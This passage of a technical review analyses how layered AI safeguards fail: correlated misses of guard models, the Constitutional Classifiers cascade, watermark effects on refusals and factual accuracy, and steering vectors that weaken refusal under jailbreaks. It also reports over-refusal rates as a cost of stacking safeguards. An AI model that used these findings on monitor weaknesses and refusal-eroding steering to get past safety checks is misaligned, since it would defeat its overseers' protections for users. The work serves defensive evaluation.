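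If the two monitors in that pair failed independently, they would be expected to miss 149 requests together at the looser thresholds. A second pair missed 190, against an expected 192. Both predictions are within the margin of error, so these monitors failed almost independently. Each pair still missed about half of the requests because the individual monitors were weak.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a more varied stack on two small, old models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat. Its seven safeguards were a guard model, two probes (simple classifiers that read the protected model's own activations), two filters for unusual text, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a method that compares the model's answers to slightly altered copies of the request. They attacked each safeguard separately and recorded which of 100 harmful requests got through. On Vicuna, results for pairs of safeguards that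 excluded the guard model had an average correlation of 0.59. Two runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguards correlated at 0.62, so the correlation between safeguards may not reflect a weakness they share.

Much of the correlation came from differences among the requests. After Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how readily the unprotected model complied with each request, the average correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.17, a reduction of 71%. On Llama 2, which refuses more, the reduction was 34%. Kohli, by contrast, found that item difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. The two studies measured difficulty differently, which may explain much of the discrepancy. Kohli used disagreement among people, who may not find the same items hard as language models do.

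The reason two classifiers miss the same requests does not affect their joint miss rate, but it does affect the remedy. If the classifiers share training data, a developer can replace one with a classifier trained on different data. If the requests are hard for every classifier of that kind, a replacement will probably miss them too.

### Error rates depend on the text

A classifier's error rate depends on the kind of text it reads, and earlier layers can change that text. Performance can also differ between requests and answers. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) compares a guard for requests with a guard of the same size for answers, using the F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms and is 100 for a perfect classifier. On one benchmark, the request guard scored 98.7 and the answer guard 96.4. On another, the request guard scored 95.9 and the answer guard 71.9, mainly because harmful answers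 were hard to recognise.

The effect of wording alone is less clear. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested six guard models on paraphrased texts. Paraphrasing flipped between 36% and 75% of confident "unsafe" verdicts, but less than 1% of confident "safe" ones. Round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that the unsafe group was small. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) found much less sensitivity in newer guards. Rewording instructions in English raised the rate of changed verdicts by at most 1.4 percentage points over the control rate for general-purpose guards. For two guards built for agents, the increases were 1.8 and 3.5 points, and translating the instructions had two to three times as large an effect. If this holds for chat assistants, a system prompt that changes the language of the answers could change a classifier's verdicts more than a watermark that only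 affects word choice.

Error rates also depend on the source of the harmful requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model let through 3% of attacks from one automated method and 19% from another, although the second method had a thirtieth of the search budget.

Tested one at a time on 100 harmless requests, the seven safeguards around Vicuna refused 60 different requests between them. If their refusals had been independent, the expected total would have been 81. With all seven running together, the stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. The system prompt and the method that alters the request both change what the model generates, so other layers act on a different computation. Correlations between the separate refusals could not have predicted those 23, because testing safeguards one at a time doesn't show how they change one another's input.

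Separate tests also overstated safety. Leaving out the guard model, the researchers attacked each of the other six safeguards alone, and 47% of the harmful requests got past every one. When they attacked all six together, 57% succeeded. Multiplying the six separate success rates would have predicted 14%. That is far too low because five of the safeguards left attack success at about 74%, the rate for the unprotected model. Multiplication counts that model's own refusals six times, as if each safeguard had added them. Compared with the unprotected model, the six safeguards together reduced successful attacks by 17 percentage points but raised false refusals from 8% to 82%, a trade few providers would accept. Better safeguards might do much better, but a provider would have to test them together to find out.

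### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

Anthropic's original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used one classifier for the request and another for the answer, and either could block the response. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The output classifier read the answer without the request, so it could not recognise answers that were harmful only in the context of the request.

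*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes three successive changes. The first was an exchange classifier, which reads the request and the answer together as the model writes. It was more robust but took 50% more compute to run. The second change put a smaller classifier in front, which escalated about 10% of traffic to the larger one. The small classifier used 77% of the cascade's compute because it had to read all the traffic.

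The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which adds almost no compute because it reads activations the model already produces. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score is a weighted average of the probe (55%) and the classifier (45%). The system refuses 0.05% of all traffic, or roughly one in 110 of the escalated exchanges.

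| System | Computation (original = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and clear, but the ranking by robustness is much less certain. With only one weakness found, the 95% confidence interval for the final system's rate runs from almost zero to 0.028 per thousand attempts, which includes the original system's rate. Together, the three newer systems had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, less than half the original rate, but the protected models and some of the test questions also changed. How much refusals fell depends on the baseline.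 The paper compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% published for the original system in 2025, while its own version of the original design refused only 0.073%. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

The best evidence that combining components helped comes from a separate test on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges. The researchers set every classifier and every combination to refuse 0.1% of a sample of ordinary conversations, so greater strictness could not explain the gain. A probe combined with a small external classifier let through substantially fewer attacks than either did alone, while combining two external classifiers helped only modestly. The two external classifiers' scores also correlated more with each other than the probe's scores did with the small classifier's. All of them were trained on similar data, so the probe's advantage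 in combination probably comes from reading activations instead of text. The researchers chose the weights for combining scores using the test data, which slightly overstates how well the combinations perform, but equal weights did almost as well.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes were far less useful. The better one blocked 89% of plain harmful requests to Vicuna but none of the attacks designed to get past it. Anthropic's probe was more elaborate and used every network layer, but the 7,000 exchanges were recordings, not attacks aimed at the probe. People did spend an estimated 1,736 hours trying to defeat the complete system, which is stronger evidence for the combination than for the probe itself.

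### The Swiss cheese argument

Safety engineers often compare layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up. This is the usual argument for defence in depth, which means relying on several imperfect protections because no single one is good enough. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates its appeal with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together only once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but still 10% of the time if the failures always coincide.

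Even slight dependence between layers can make the combined miss rate much higher than independence would predict. Suppose each layer misses 10% of harmful requests, including 1% that every layer misses, and the layers fail independently on the rest. The correlation between any two layers is then only 0.09, which a developer could easily overlook. Two layers together miss 1.8% of harmful requests, three miss 1.07%, and ten miss 1%. The tenth layer catches almost no additional harmful requests but adds its own false refusals.

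Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques, mostly training methods, against seven conditions under which they might fail, and tentatively conclude that many failure modes are shared. Their analysis is theoretical and does not estimate correlations. They recommend that research often favour techniques with unusual failure modes over more reliable ones that fail along with the rest. A less reliable classifier can lower the joint miss rate more than a better one if its misses are independent of the existing classifier's. If the existing classifier misses 10% of harmful cases, adding one that misses 5%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, leaves a joint miss rate of 3.8%. Adding an independent one that misses 20% leaves 2%.

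Giving layers different evidence can make them more independent. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) studied monitors that check payments proposed by an AI agent. Monitors relying on the same record could be misled together into approving a fraud, whichever model they used. A rule that required approvals based on at least two separate records blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best rule that counted votes, and was equally safe on new data. Zanolini also notes that requiring every monitor to approve is the safest rule but blocks the most legitimate actions. A chat assistant seldom has independent records to consult because its classifiers all read the same conversation, though activations may be the nearest substitute.

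The argument for stacking classifiers is strongest when failures are accidental and have unrelated causes, and no classifier interferes with the others. It is weaker against an adversary who adapts to the whole stack, because the adversary searches for inputs on which all the classifiers fail, and error rates measured on a fixed test set then no longer apply.

Developers can measure dependence directly by running the second classifier on harmful answers that the first one missed. But a good classifier leaves few of them. If it misses 1%, a test set of 10,000 harmful answers yields only about 100 misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed had the same problem with their guard model, which blocked so much that they could hardly estimate its correlation with anything else.

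## Experiments on watermarks and alignment

Developers add a watermark only to make text identifiable, so experiments with watermarks test whether a layer with no safety purpose can still affect safety. The results suggest that it can, but the size of the effect is less certain than the headline figures imply.

### The KGW and Gumbel watermarks

KGW, named after the initials of its first three inventors, is the biased watermark from the pharmacy account. Before each token, the software combines a secret key with the last h tokens to seed a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into "green" tokens, whose logits get the bias δ, and "red" ones. A detector that has the key can rebuild every list without running the model. If a text of T tokens contains s green ones, and a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green at each step, the detector computes

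z = (s − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

In 200 tokens with γ = 0.25, chance alone gives about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.1. A text with 100 green tokens has a z-score of 8.2, far too high to be a coincidence.

The Gumbel watermark, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in 2023, adds no bias. Here the key and the last h tokens determine a number rᵢ between 0 and 1 for each token i in the vocabulary, and the software picks the token with the highest value of

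log pᵢ − log(−log rᵢ)

where pᵢ is the token's probability under the model. The second term, including its minus sign, is called Gumbel noise. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 90% and an r of 0.30, while "no" has a probability of 10% and an r of 0.95. Their scores are −0.29 and 0.67, so the software writes "no". If the r values are random, each token wins with exactly its original probability. The detector adds up log(1/(1 − r)) over the tokens in a text. Ordinary text averages 1 per token, and watermarked text scores higher because tokens with an r near 1 win more often. The "no" in this example contributes 3.0.

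Once the key is fixed, nothing random remains, which is why best-of-four could receive four identical drafts in the pharmacy account.

### Opposite effects in different models

Verma and colleagues added each watermark to four small chat models: Phi-3-Mini, Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA-8B. They sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They tested truthfulness with TruthfulQA, safety with 3,819 harmful prompts, and false refusals with 680 harmless prompts. GPT-4o-mini scored truthfulness from 0 to 5 and labelled answers to the harmful prompts as safe or unsafe.

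Truthfulness fell in all four models with both watermarks, and KGW generally did more damage. Refusals moved in opposite directions:

| Model | Watermark | Change in false refusals | Change in unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | KGW | +14.2% | fewer |
| Phi-3-Mini | Gumbel | +43.5% | fewer |
| Qwen2-7B | KGW | −7.0% | +1.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | Gumbel | −9.1% | +3.9% |

Phi-3-Mini became too cautious, which Verma and colleagues call "guard amplification", and Qwen2-7B became less safe, which they call "guard attenuation". LLaMA-8B and Mistral-7B also gave more unsafe answers, while their false refusals hardly changed.

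The reported increases are probably in percentage points, though they could be relative. An appendix, referring to a chart of changes, mentions about 100 false refusals for Phi-3-Mini with KGW, which is close to 14.2% of the 680 harmless requests, or 97. If the figures are percentage points, the Gumbel watermark made Phi-3-Mini refuse almost 300 more of the harmless requests and made Qwen2-7B give about 150 more unsafe answers. If they were relative and Phi-3-Mini had started from 100 refusals, the Gumbel watermark would have added only about 44.

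If the draws for different prompts are independent, the 95% margin of error for a difference is at most 5.3 points on 680 prompts and 2.2 points on 3,819. In that case, the 1.2-point rise is the only one of the six numbers in the table that could easily be sampling noise.

The choice of judge is a bigger concern. Han, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Watermarking under Jailbreaking*, tested six watermarks on four models under jailbreak attacks. Watermarking could raise the attack success rate reported by a judge, especially with biased schemes. But the increase often did not appear in human ratings or in scores from StrongREJECT, which measures how far an answer fulfils the harmful request. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers repeated unchanged harmful requests many times and measured success rates of 100% with a check for refusal phrases, 50% with a language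 model that scored the content, and 42% with an informal manual review.

Some of the unsafe answers that Verma and colleagues counted may therefore help nobody. In one of their printed examples, the watermarked model responds to a request for a hacking tutorial by announcing one in garbled terms, and the printed part contains no usable instruction. The failure to refuse is still a real change in behaviour, but it matters less than a working answer would.

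### The distortion-free puzzle

The Gumbel watermark changed refusals more than KGW in both models, although it is the one that researchers call "distortion-free". The label means only that the watermark leaves the output distribution unchanged on average over random keys, so any particular key can still distort it. *SimpleMark* (2026) gives a minimal example in which a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability. With one key the watermarked model always outputs 0, and with the other it always outputs 1, so the average over the two keys matches the original distribution even though neither key preserves it.

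Providers typically use one key for many answers. *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (2024) distinguishes between guarantees of no distortion over one token, one whole answer and many answers. It proves that existing schemes must eventually reuse the same noise, so schemes that hash recent tokens can guarantee no distortion over at most one whole answer. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) proposes a scheme that starts each answer at a random point in a long secret sequence. Avoiding reuse requires this sequence to be very long. For the distortion over T answers of m tokens to become negligible, its length must grow faster than m·T², which is about 92 million for 680 answers of 200 tokens. Detection takes longer as the sequence grows.

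How much one key can change the refusal rate depends on which tokens the software hashes. Chat software inserts the same few tokens before every answer to mark the start of the model's turn. If h is so small that the hash covers only these tokens, the first token of every answer gets the same noise, whatever the user asked. The first token often determines whether the model refuses or complies. If only two tokens compete, the key sets a threshold between 0 and 1 under the Gumbel rule, and the model refuses every prompt for which its probability of refusing exceeds that threshold.

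Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 20% chance of refusing each of 60% of the harmless prompts, and a 7.5% chance of refusing each of the others. Without a watermark it refuses 15% of them. With a watermark, the result depends on the key:

| Threshold set by the key | Share of keys | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Above 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Between 7.5% and 20% | 12.5% | 60% |
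| Below 7.5% | 7.5% | 100% |
| Average over all keys | – | 15% |

The guarantee holds because the average is still 15%, but one key in eight raises false refusals by 45 points, about the same increase as in Phi-3-Mini. The margins of error above do not account for this because they assume a separate draw for each prompt.

KGW has a similar weakness, because its list of green tokens for the first position would also be the same for every prompt. Models differ in their vocabularies and in the tokens that open an answer, so the same key could favour a refusing word in Phi-3-Mini and a complying word in Qwen2-7B. Verma and colleagues remark that refusal words may fall outside the favoured set. This can explain such differences between models only if the lists recur, because if every list were new, no word would be favoured more than another in the long run.

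If the hash covers part of the user's request, the noise differs from prompt to prompt and its effect mostly averages out over 680 prompts. A shift of 43.5 points would then need another cause, possibly the implementation. Verma and colleagues altered the Gumbel scheme to get different drafts for best-of-n selection. Their version draws token i with a probability proportional to pᵢ · e^(Gᵢ), where Gᵢ is the Gumbel noise, instead of picking the token with the highest score. They evaluated this version on the same four models, and it is unclear whether the Gumbel results in the table come from it or from the standard scheme.

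The altered scheme is not distortion-free, as Verma and colleagues acknowledge. With two possible tokens, it lowers the probability of a 90% token to 81.6%, averaged over the noise. They describe the distortion as bounded, since no probability moves by more than about 8 points in the two-token case. But the relative change is large for rare tokens. By the same calculation, a 1% token rises to 3.7%, and a one-in-a-million token becomes about 13 times as likely. The factor keeps growing as tokens get rarer, so no finite bound on max divergence holds in every context. By comparison, KGW with a bias of 2 raised a 1% complying token to 2.3% on average in the pharmacy account.

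These two explanations fit different results. An unlucky key can push a score in either direction, but truthfulness fell in all four models, which looks more like a systematic effect such as the flattening of probabilities. Flattening alone doesn't explain the jump in Phi-3-Mini's refusals well, because it shifts a single choice between two tokens by at most 9 points. Shifts over several tokens could add up to more, but a key that happened to favour refusal would be a simpler explanation.

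Verma and colleagues found unsafe shifts in three larger models of 14 to 27 billion parameters, so the effect is not confined to very small models. Truthfulness, however, stayed near the baseline in two of the three. In LLaMA-8B, reward scores fell appreciably only at temperatures above 0.6. All the explanations above predict this pattern, because a watermark has less effect on which token is chosen when the model is nearly certain of each token. None of these checks varied the key, which would be the most direct test. Averaged over 20 keys, an exactly distortion-free scheme should come close to the unwatermarked rate, and the spread between keys would show how much the choice of key matters.

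*Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) comes closer to such a test, but for images. It measures how far 10,000 images made with one fixed key differ from 10,000 made without a watermark, and uses the difference between two unwatermarked sets as a baseline. For language models, a second unwatermarked run on the same prompts would take little compute and would show how much refusals vary without a watermark. A provider could also try several keys on refusal prompts before choosing one.

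### Alignment Resampling

Verma and colleagues propose a remedy called Alignment Resampling, which selects the best of n watermarked drafts. It works with KGW unchanged, but the Gumbel watermark needs the altered scheme.

With four drafts, all four models were at least as truthful as they were without a watermark. Unsafe answers and false refusals also fell. A second reward model gave similar results, except that Phi-3-Mini with KGW refused slightly more harmless requests. Four drafts also restored most of what the three larger models had lost.

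The theory behind the method is the bound from the pharmacy account: for normally distributed rewards, selection gains at least 0.68σ · √(ln n), from which the watermark's loss L is subtracted. The constant 0.68 is 1/√(π ln 2), which makes the gain for two drafts, 0.56σ, exactly the expected maximum of two normal draws. Verma and colleagues state that the bound is tight and that the gain approaches this formula as n grows. This is wrong for normal rewards. The expected maximum of n normal draws approaches σ√(2 ln n), so for large n the bound captures slightly less than half of the gain:

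| Drafts | Gain according to the bound | Exact gain | √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.56σ | 1.18σ |
| 4 | 0.80σ | 1.03σ | 1.67σ |
| 100 | 1.45σ | 2.51σ | 3.03σ |
| 1,000 | 1.78σ | 3.24σ | 3.72σ |

The error does not undermine the method, because the bound is too pessimistic and the recommended n is small. But it makes it unclear why the rewards for LLaMA-8B followed the lower formula closely in the experiments. One possible reason is that σ was measured across all prompts. It would then include differences between easy and hard prompts, but selection can use only differences among answers to the same prompt, so the theory would overestimate the gain.

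The assumption of normal rewards matters more when the score is binary, such as safe or unsafe. Suppose 10% of the answers to a prompt are unsafe and the reward model always scores safe answers above unsafe ones. Picking the higher-scoring of two drafts cuts the unsafe rate to 1%. This tenfold reduction is a gain of only 0.3 standard deviations, where the normal formula predicts 0.56. If the reward model always scored unsafe answers higher, the same selection would raise the rate to 19%. If every draft is unsafe, selection cannot help. A provider therefore cannot work out the rate of unsafe answers from a gain in average reward.

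Selection could also weaken the watermark by favouring drafts with a fainter signal. Verma and colleagues tested this with two drafts on 1,024 prompts and found little harm to detection. For LLaMA-8B, the detector's F1 score stayed at 0.937 with KGW and fell from 0.959 to 0.955 with the Gumbel watermark. The largest drop, from 0.937 to 0.929, was in Qwen2.5-14B with KGW. However, the detectors were lenient, wrongly flagging between 4% and 10% of unwatermarked texts, and the test did not cover four drafts, the number that reliably restored truthfulness.

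### Repair or a separate gain

Best-of-n can restore a watermarked model's original reward score without repairing the damage the watermark caused. It usually raises reward scores even without a watermark, so the improvement might be a separate benefit that happens to be as large as the loss. Running best-of-n on the unwatermarked model as well would test this, but Verma and colleagues do not report that comparison.

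Their own assumptions imply that selection repairs nothing. If the watermark lowers the average reward by L and leaves the spread unchanged, two drafts add 0.56σ with or without it:

| | One draft | Best of two |
|---|---|---|
| Without watermark | 0 | 0.56σ |
| With watermark | −L | 0.56σ − L |

The watermark causes a loss of L in both columns, so the interaction effect is exactly zero. A provider that already uses best-of-n would still lose L by adding a watermark. It could compensate by drawing more drafts, but each extra draft takes computation, and more drafts would improve the unwatermarked system too.

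Whether selecting among drafts repairs the watermark's damage to safety depends on whether the damage is measured in absolute or relative terms. Suppose the bare model gives unsafe answers 4% of the time on every prompt and the watermarked model 10%. If a reward model that always prefers safe answers picks between two drafts, these rates fall to 0.16% and 1%. The gap shrinks from 6 percentage points to less than 1, but the watermark now makes unsafe answers about six times as common instead of two and a half times. A provider that counts harmed users would reasonably care more about the absolute gap.

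When Verma and colleagues selected the draft with the lowest perplexity instead of the highest reward, KGW's loss of reward did not shrink, and the Gumbel watermark's loss shrank only slightly. Drawing more drafts and choosing the most fluent one is therefore not enough to recover the lost reward. The researchers also report that the shifts in alignment persist after they control for perplexity. This makes it less likely that clumsy wording caused the shifts, but it does not show whether selecting by reward repairs the watermark's damage or adds an independent gain.

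### Factual errors and other decoding methods

The clearest evidence of harm from watermarks comes from tests of factual accuracy. In *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models a Wikipedia paragraph and asked for facts stated in it, such as a date or a quantity. They generated 1,000 answers with and without each watermark, using the same settings, then took the number of answers the watermark made wrong and subtracted the number it corrected. They checked answers about most facts against the paragraph using fixed rules rather than a language model judge, which avoids the problem that Han and colleagues found.

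They also tuned each watermark to the same detectability, so that a weak watermark could not look harmless merely because it was hard to detect. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell by this many percentage points when the detector caught 50%, 90% or 98% of watermarked texts and wrongly flagged 1% of the others:

| Watermark | 50% caught | 90% caught | 98% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 2.1 | 12.9 | 22.3 |
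| SWEET | 2.3 | 15.0 | 23.1 |
| GumbelSoft | 2.0 | 8.3 | 18.2 |
| DiPmark | 0.7 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Gumbel (standard) | 0.6 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| SynthID-style | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

The results for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B were similar. The losses from KGW are large partly because the task leaves little freedom of wording. The unwatermarked answers had a perplexity of only 1.45, close to the minimum of 1, so the watermark had to be strong to be detectable. At 90% detection, KGW raised perplexity to 13, and one strongly watermarked answer contained misspelt words and broken units. A provider that accepted a lower detection rate or generated longer answers could use a weaker watermark.

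SWEET was meant to avoid this damage by not watermarking tokens when the model is nearly certain of them. It did no better than KGW, because the model is often uncertain about the exact number or name even when the paragraph contains it.

Like the altered Gumbel scheme, GumbelSoft draws from the noisy scores instead of taking the highest. At 90% detection, it lost more than twice as much accuracy as the standard scheme. This supports the suspicion that the altered scheme caused some of the damage Verma and colleagues measured, although the settings of the two schemes may differ.

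Even with the standard Gumbel watermark, all three models lost about 4 points. Luck in the choice of key may again have contributed, as may the tuning. The standard scheme has no strength setting, so Verma and colleagues could vary its signal only through temperature. Changing the temperature to make the watermark easier to detect may itself reduce accuracy. Unbiased Watermark, another scheme designed to preserve the distribution, turned 7.1% of the answers from right to wrong and 3.5% from wrong to right, a net loss of 3.6 points. Ye and colleagues report a 95% interval of 3.1 to 3.9 for this loss, but a standard calculation for 1,000 pairs with this many changes in each direction gives a much wider interval of about 1.6 to 5.6, which still excludes zero.

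Ye and colleagues propose two ways a watermark can cause factual errors. It can directly change the choice of a factual token, for example when it happens to favour a wrong date. It can also change earlier words, after which the model pays less attention to the relevant part of the paragraph. To isolate the second mechanism, they switched the watermark off whenever the next token was a fact. Attention to the supporting words still fell as the watermark signal in the earlier text grew stronger. It fell further when they asked the same question later in a series. After about 70 tokens, most of the remaining errors came from this loss of attention. A safety test with short answers would therefore underestimate the effect on long ones.

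They then built a remedy for each mechanism. The first leaves tokens that carry facts unwatermarked, and the second increases the model's attention to those facts in the paragraph. With KGW at 90% detection, the first cut the loss from 12.9 points to 2.4, and both together cut it to 0.9. They retuned the watermark to the same detection rate each time, so the improvement did not come from a weaker signal. Both remedies require locating the facts, which is easier with a supplied paragraph than in open conversation.

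Ye and colleagues also combined KGW with two general decoding methods for reducing false statements. DoLa compares the predictions of early and late network layers, and DeCoRe compares the model with a version whose ability to retrieve information from the context is impaired. At 90% detection, they give:

| Set-up | Loss of accuracy (points) | Perplexity | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW alone | 12.9 | 12.98 | 1.48 |
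| KGW with DoLa | 9.6 | 2.84 | 1.40 |
| KGW with DeCoRe | 3.2 | 6.74 | 1.10 |
| KGW with both targeted remedies | 0.9 | 5.35 | 1.46 |

DoLa produced the most fluent text but recovered only a quarter of the lost factual accuracy, which is consistent with the failure of perplexity-based selection. These combinations, like Alignment Resampling, were not compared with the same methods on an unwatermarked model. DoLa and DeCoRe might have raised accuracy by a similar amount there, in which case they did not repair damage specific to KGW.

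Medical studies report the same kind of damage. *Factuality Beyond Coherence* (2025) found that watermarked medical text lost factual accuracy even though detectors recognised it well. *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* tested five watermarks on 11 language models and 7 models that also read images. It found corrupted words and invented medical terms, and in image tasks the watermarked models omitted or wrongly attributed more findings. In one example from Ye and colleagues, a patient's lowest night-time glucose reading changes from 78 to 73 mg/dL in an otherwise readable answer. Nothing in such a sentence would trigger a safety classifier, and a reward model that does not check the number against the patient's record could easily score it above the alternatives. The pharmacy would have to test its watermark on doses and readings as well as on refusals.

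## Experiments on steering vectors and refusal

Developers use steering vectors, unlike watermarks, to change a model's behaviour, usually in a single way, such as reducing flattery. Experiments show that other behaviours often change too, including whether the model refuses harmful requests.

### How researchers build the vectors

A widely used recipe, contrastive activation addition, starts from questions with two possible answers, only one of which shows the behaviour. For a sycophancy vector, a question might mention the user's opinion, and one of the answers would agree with it. The researcher runs the model on each question twice, once with each answer, and records the activations h at the position of the answer in a chosen network layer. The steering vector is the average difference:

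v = average of [ h(question, answer with the behaviour) − h(question, answer without it) ]

Averaging the differences cancels out what is specific to individual questions. If three questions give the differences (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0), the vector is their average, (2, 0). Real activations have thousands of numbers, and the differences agree less closely. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors for 36 behaviours in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Vectors worked better when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. Steering still moved the model away from the desired answer in about a third of the test cases, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

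Researchers find the refusal direction in a similar way, by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones:

r = average h(harmful request) − average h(harmless request)

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, followed the method of Arditi and colleagues (2024). They computed one candidate refusal direction per layer from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, and chose the one whose removal from the activations most reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding the chosen direction also had to make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it had to leave the answers to those requests almost unchanged (average KL divergence below 0.1).

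### Attack success under steering

Li and colleagues tested nine steering vectors, none of them designed to affect refusal, on the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They varied the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5 and used 100 harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench, both plain and with each of two simple attacks. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

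In the most striking case, Qwen 14B gave harmful answers to 4% of the requests without steering and to 42% when steered towards "self-awareness". When the researchers also added a simple attack, the rate reached 80%. But on average across all vectors and strengths, steering changed this model's rate by only 3.3 percentage points without an attack and by 20.6 points with one of the attacks. Across all models and settings, steering raised attack success by up to 57 points and lowered it by up to 50.

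Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally made the models easier to attack, while a vector for cooperating with other AI systems made them harder to attack. Negative strengths roughly reversed these effects. The pharmacy subtracts a sycophancy vector, so its assistant would probably become more cautious, but greater caution can bring more false refusals. In the Qwen models, a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights lowered attack success but sharply increased false refusals, while the self-awareness vector reduced false refusals. These changes would have been hard to detect with general ability tests, since scores on two knowledge benchmarks changed by no more than about 3 points in four of the six models.

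### Overlap with the refusal direction

The meaning of a behaviour did not reliably predict its effect on safety, so Li and colleagues looked at geometry instead. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For each steering vector, the researchers calculated its cosine similarity with the refusal direction and how quickly attack success (ASR) rose with the steering strength:

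slope = [ ASR(1.5) − ASR(−1.5) ] / 3

They then fitted a straight line through the nine vectors of each model. R² is the share of the variation in slopes that the line accounts for. The last two columns below show a further experiment, in which they removed the refusal component from each vector before steering:

| Model | R², no attack | R², first attack | R², second attack | Average change in ASR, first attack | Same, refusal component removed |
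|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Llama 7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 13.5 | 11.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 20.6 | 17.4 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 12.7 | 10.2 |

Under the first attack, R² is at least 0.85 in five models. Vectors that point against the refusal direction make these models easier to attack, and vectors that point along it make them harder. R² is only 0.02 for Qwen 3B, but this is weak evidence against the theory because steering changed the model's rate by only one or two percentage points under that attack, which left almost nothing to predict. The relation holds for Qwen 3B in the other two settings.

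Nine points per model is a small sample. If we treat the nine behaviours as a random selection, the 95% confidence interval for an R² of 0.87 runs from about 0.48 to 0.97. The researchers also did not use the fitted lines to predict the effects of new vectors.

To test whether the overlap causes the damage, they subtracted the refusal component from each vector:

v⊥ = v − (v · r̂) r̂

where r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. The result is exactly perpendicular to the refusal direction. If that direction were the whole cause, steering would no longer affect attack success. In fact, the average change shrank by only 15% to 25% in most cases.

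Li and colleagues offer two explanations. Refusal may depend on several directions, so a vector perpendicular to one can still overlap with others. Later layers may also turn the remaining vector into something that affects refusal, because their computation is nonlinear. The first explanation is consistent with both a high R² and a weak repair. Vectors that oppose the known refusal direction probably tend to oppose the unknown ones too, so the cosine can predict the damage well even if opposition to the known direction causes only a small part of it.

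### Plain requests and jailbreaks

A developer could also try to protect refusal while building the vector. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested this on vectors meant to reduce false refusals, such as refusing to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. An intervention is specific if it changes only what it should, and they distinguish three kinds of specificity. General specificity means preserving fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means preserving closely related behaviour, here refusing harmful requests. Robust specificity means preserving that related behaviour under unusual conditions such as jailbreaks.

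They compared five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Four of the methods learned from examples that included harmful requests paired with refusals. The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, computes one direction for false refusals and another for justified ones, and makes the first perpendicular to the second. All but one of the methods clearly reduced false refusals, and general abilities mostly survived. The safety scores below come from Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, and the ranges cover the five methods:

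| Model | Plain harmful requests, unsteered | Change with steering | With jailbreaks, unsteered | Change with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% safe | −10 to +1 points | 55% safe | −30 to −19 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88% | −3 to +5 | 60% | −18 to −5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95% | −8 to +1 | 92% | −15 to −8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 92% | +4 | 60% | −16 to −10 |

A provider that tested only plain harmful requests would have approved most of these vectors and recorded an improvement for Gemma. Partial orthogonalisation did not solve the problem. In Llama 3.1 8B, the resulting vector still lowered safety by 3 points on plain requests and by 25 points under jailbreaks, although it was perpendicular to the direction for justified refusals.

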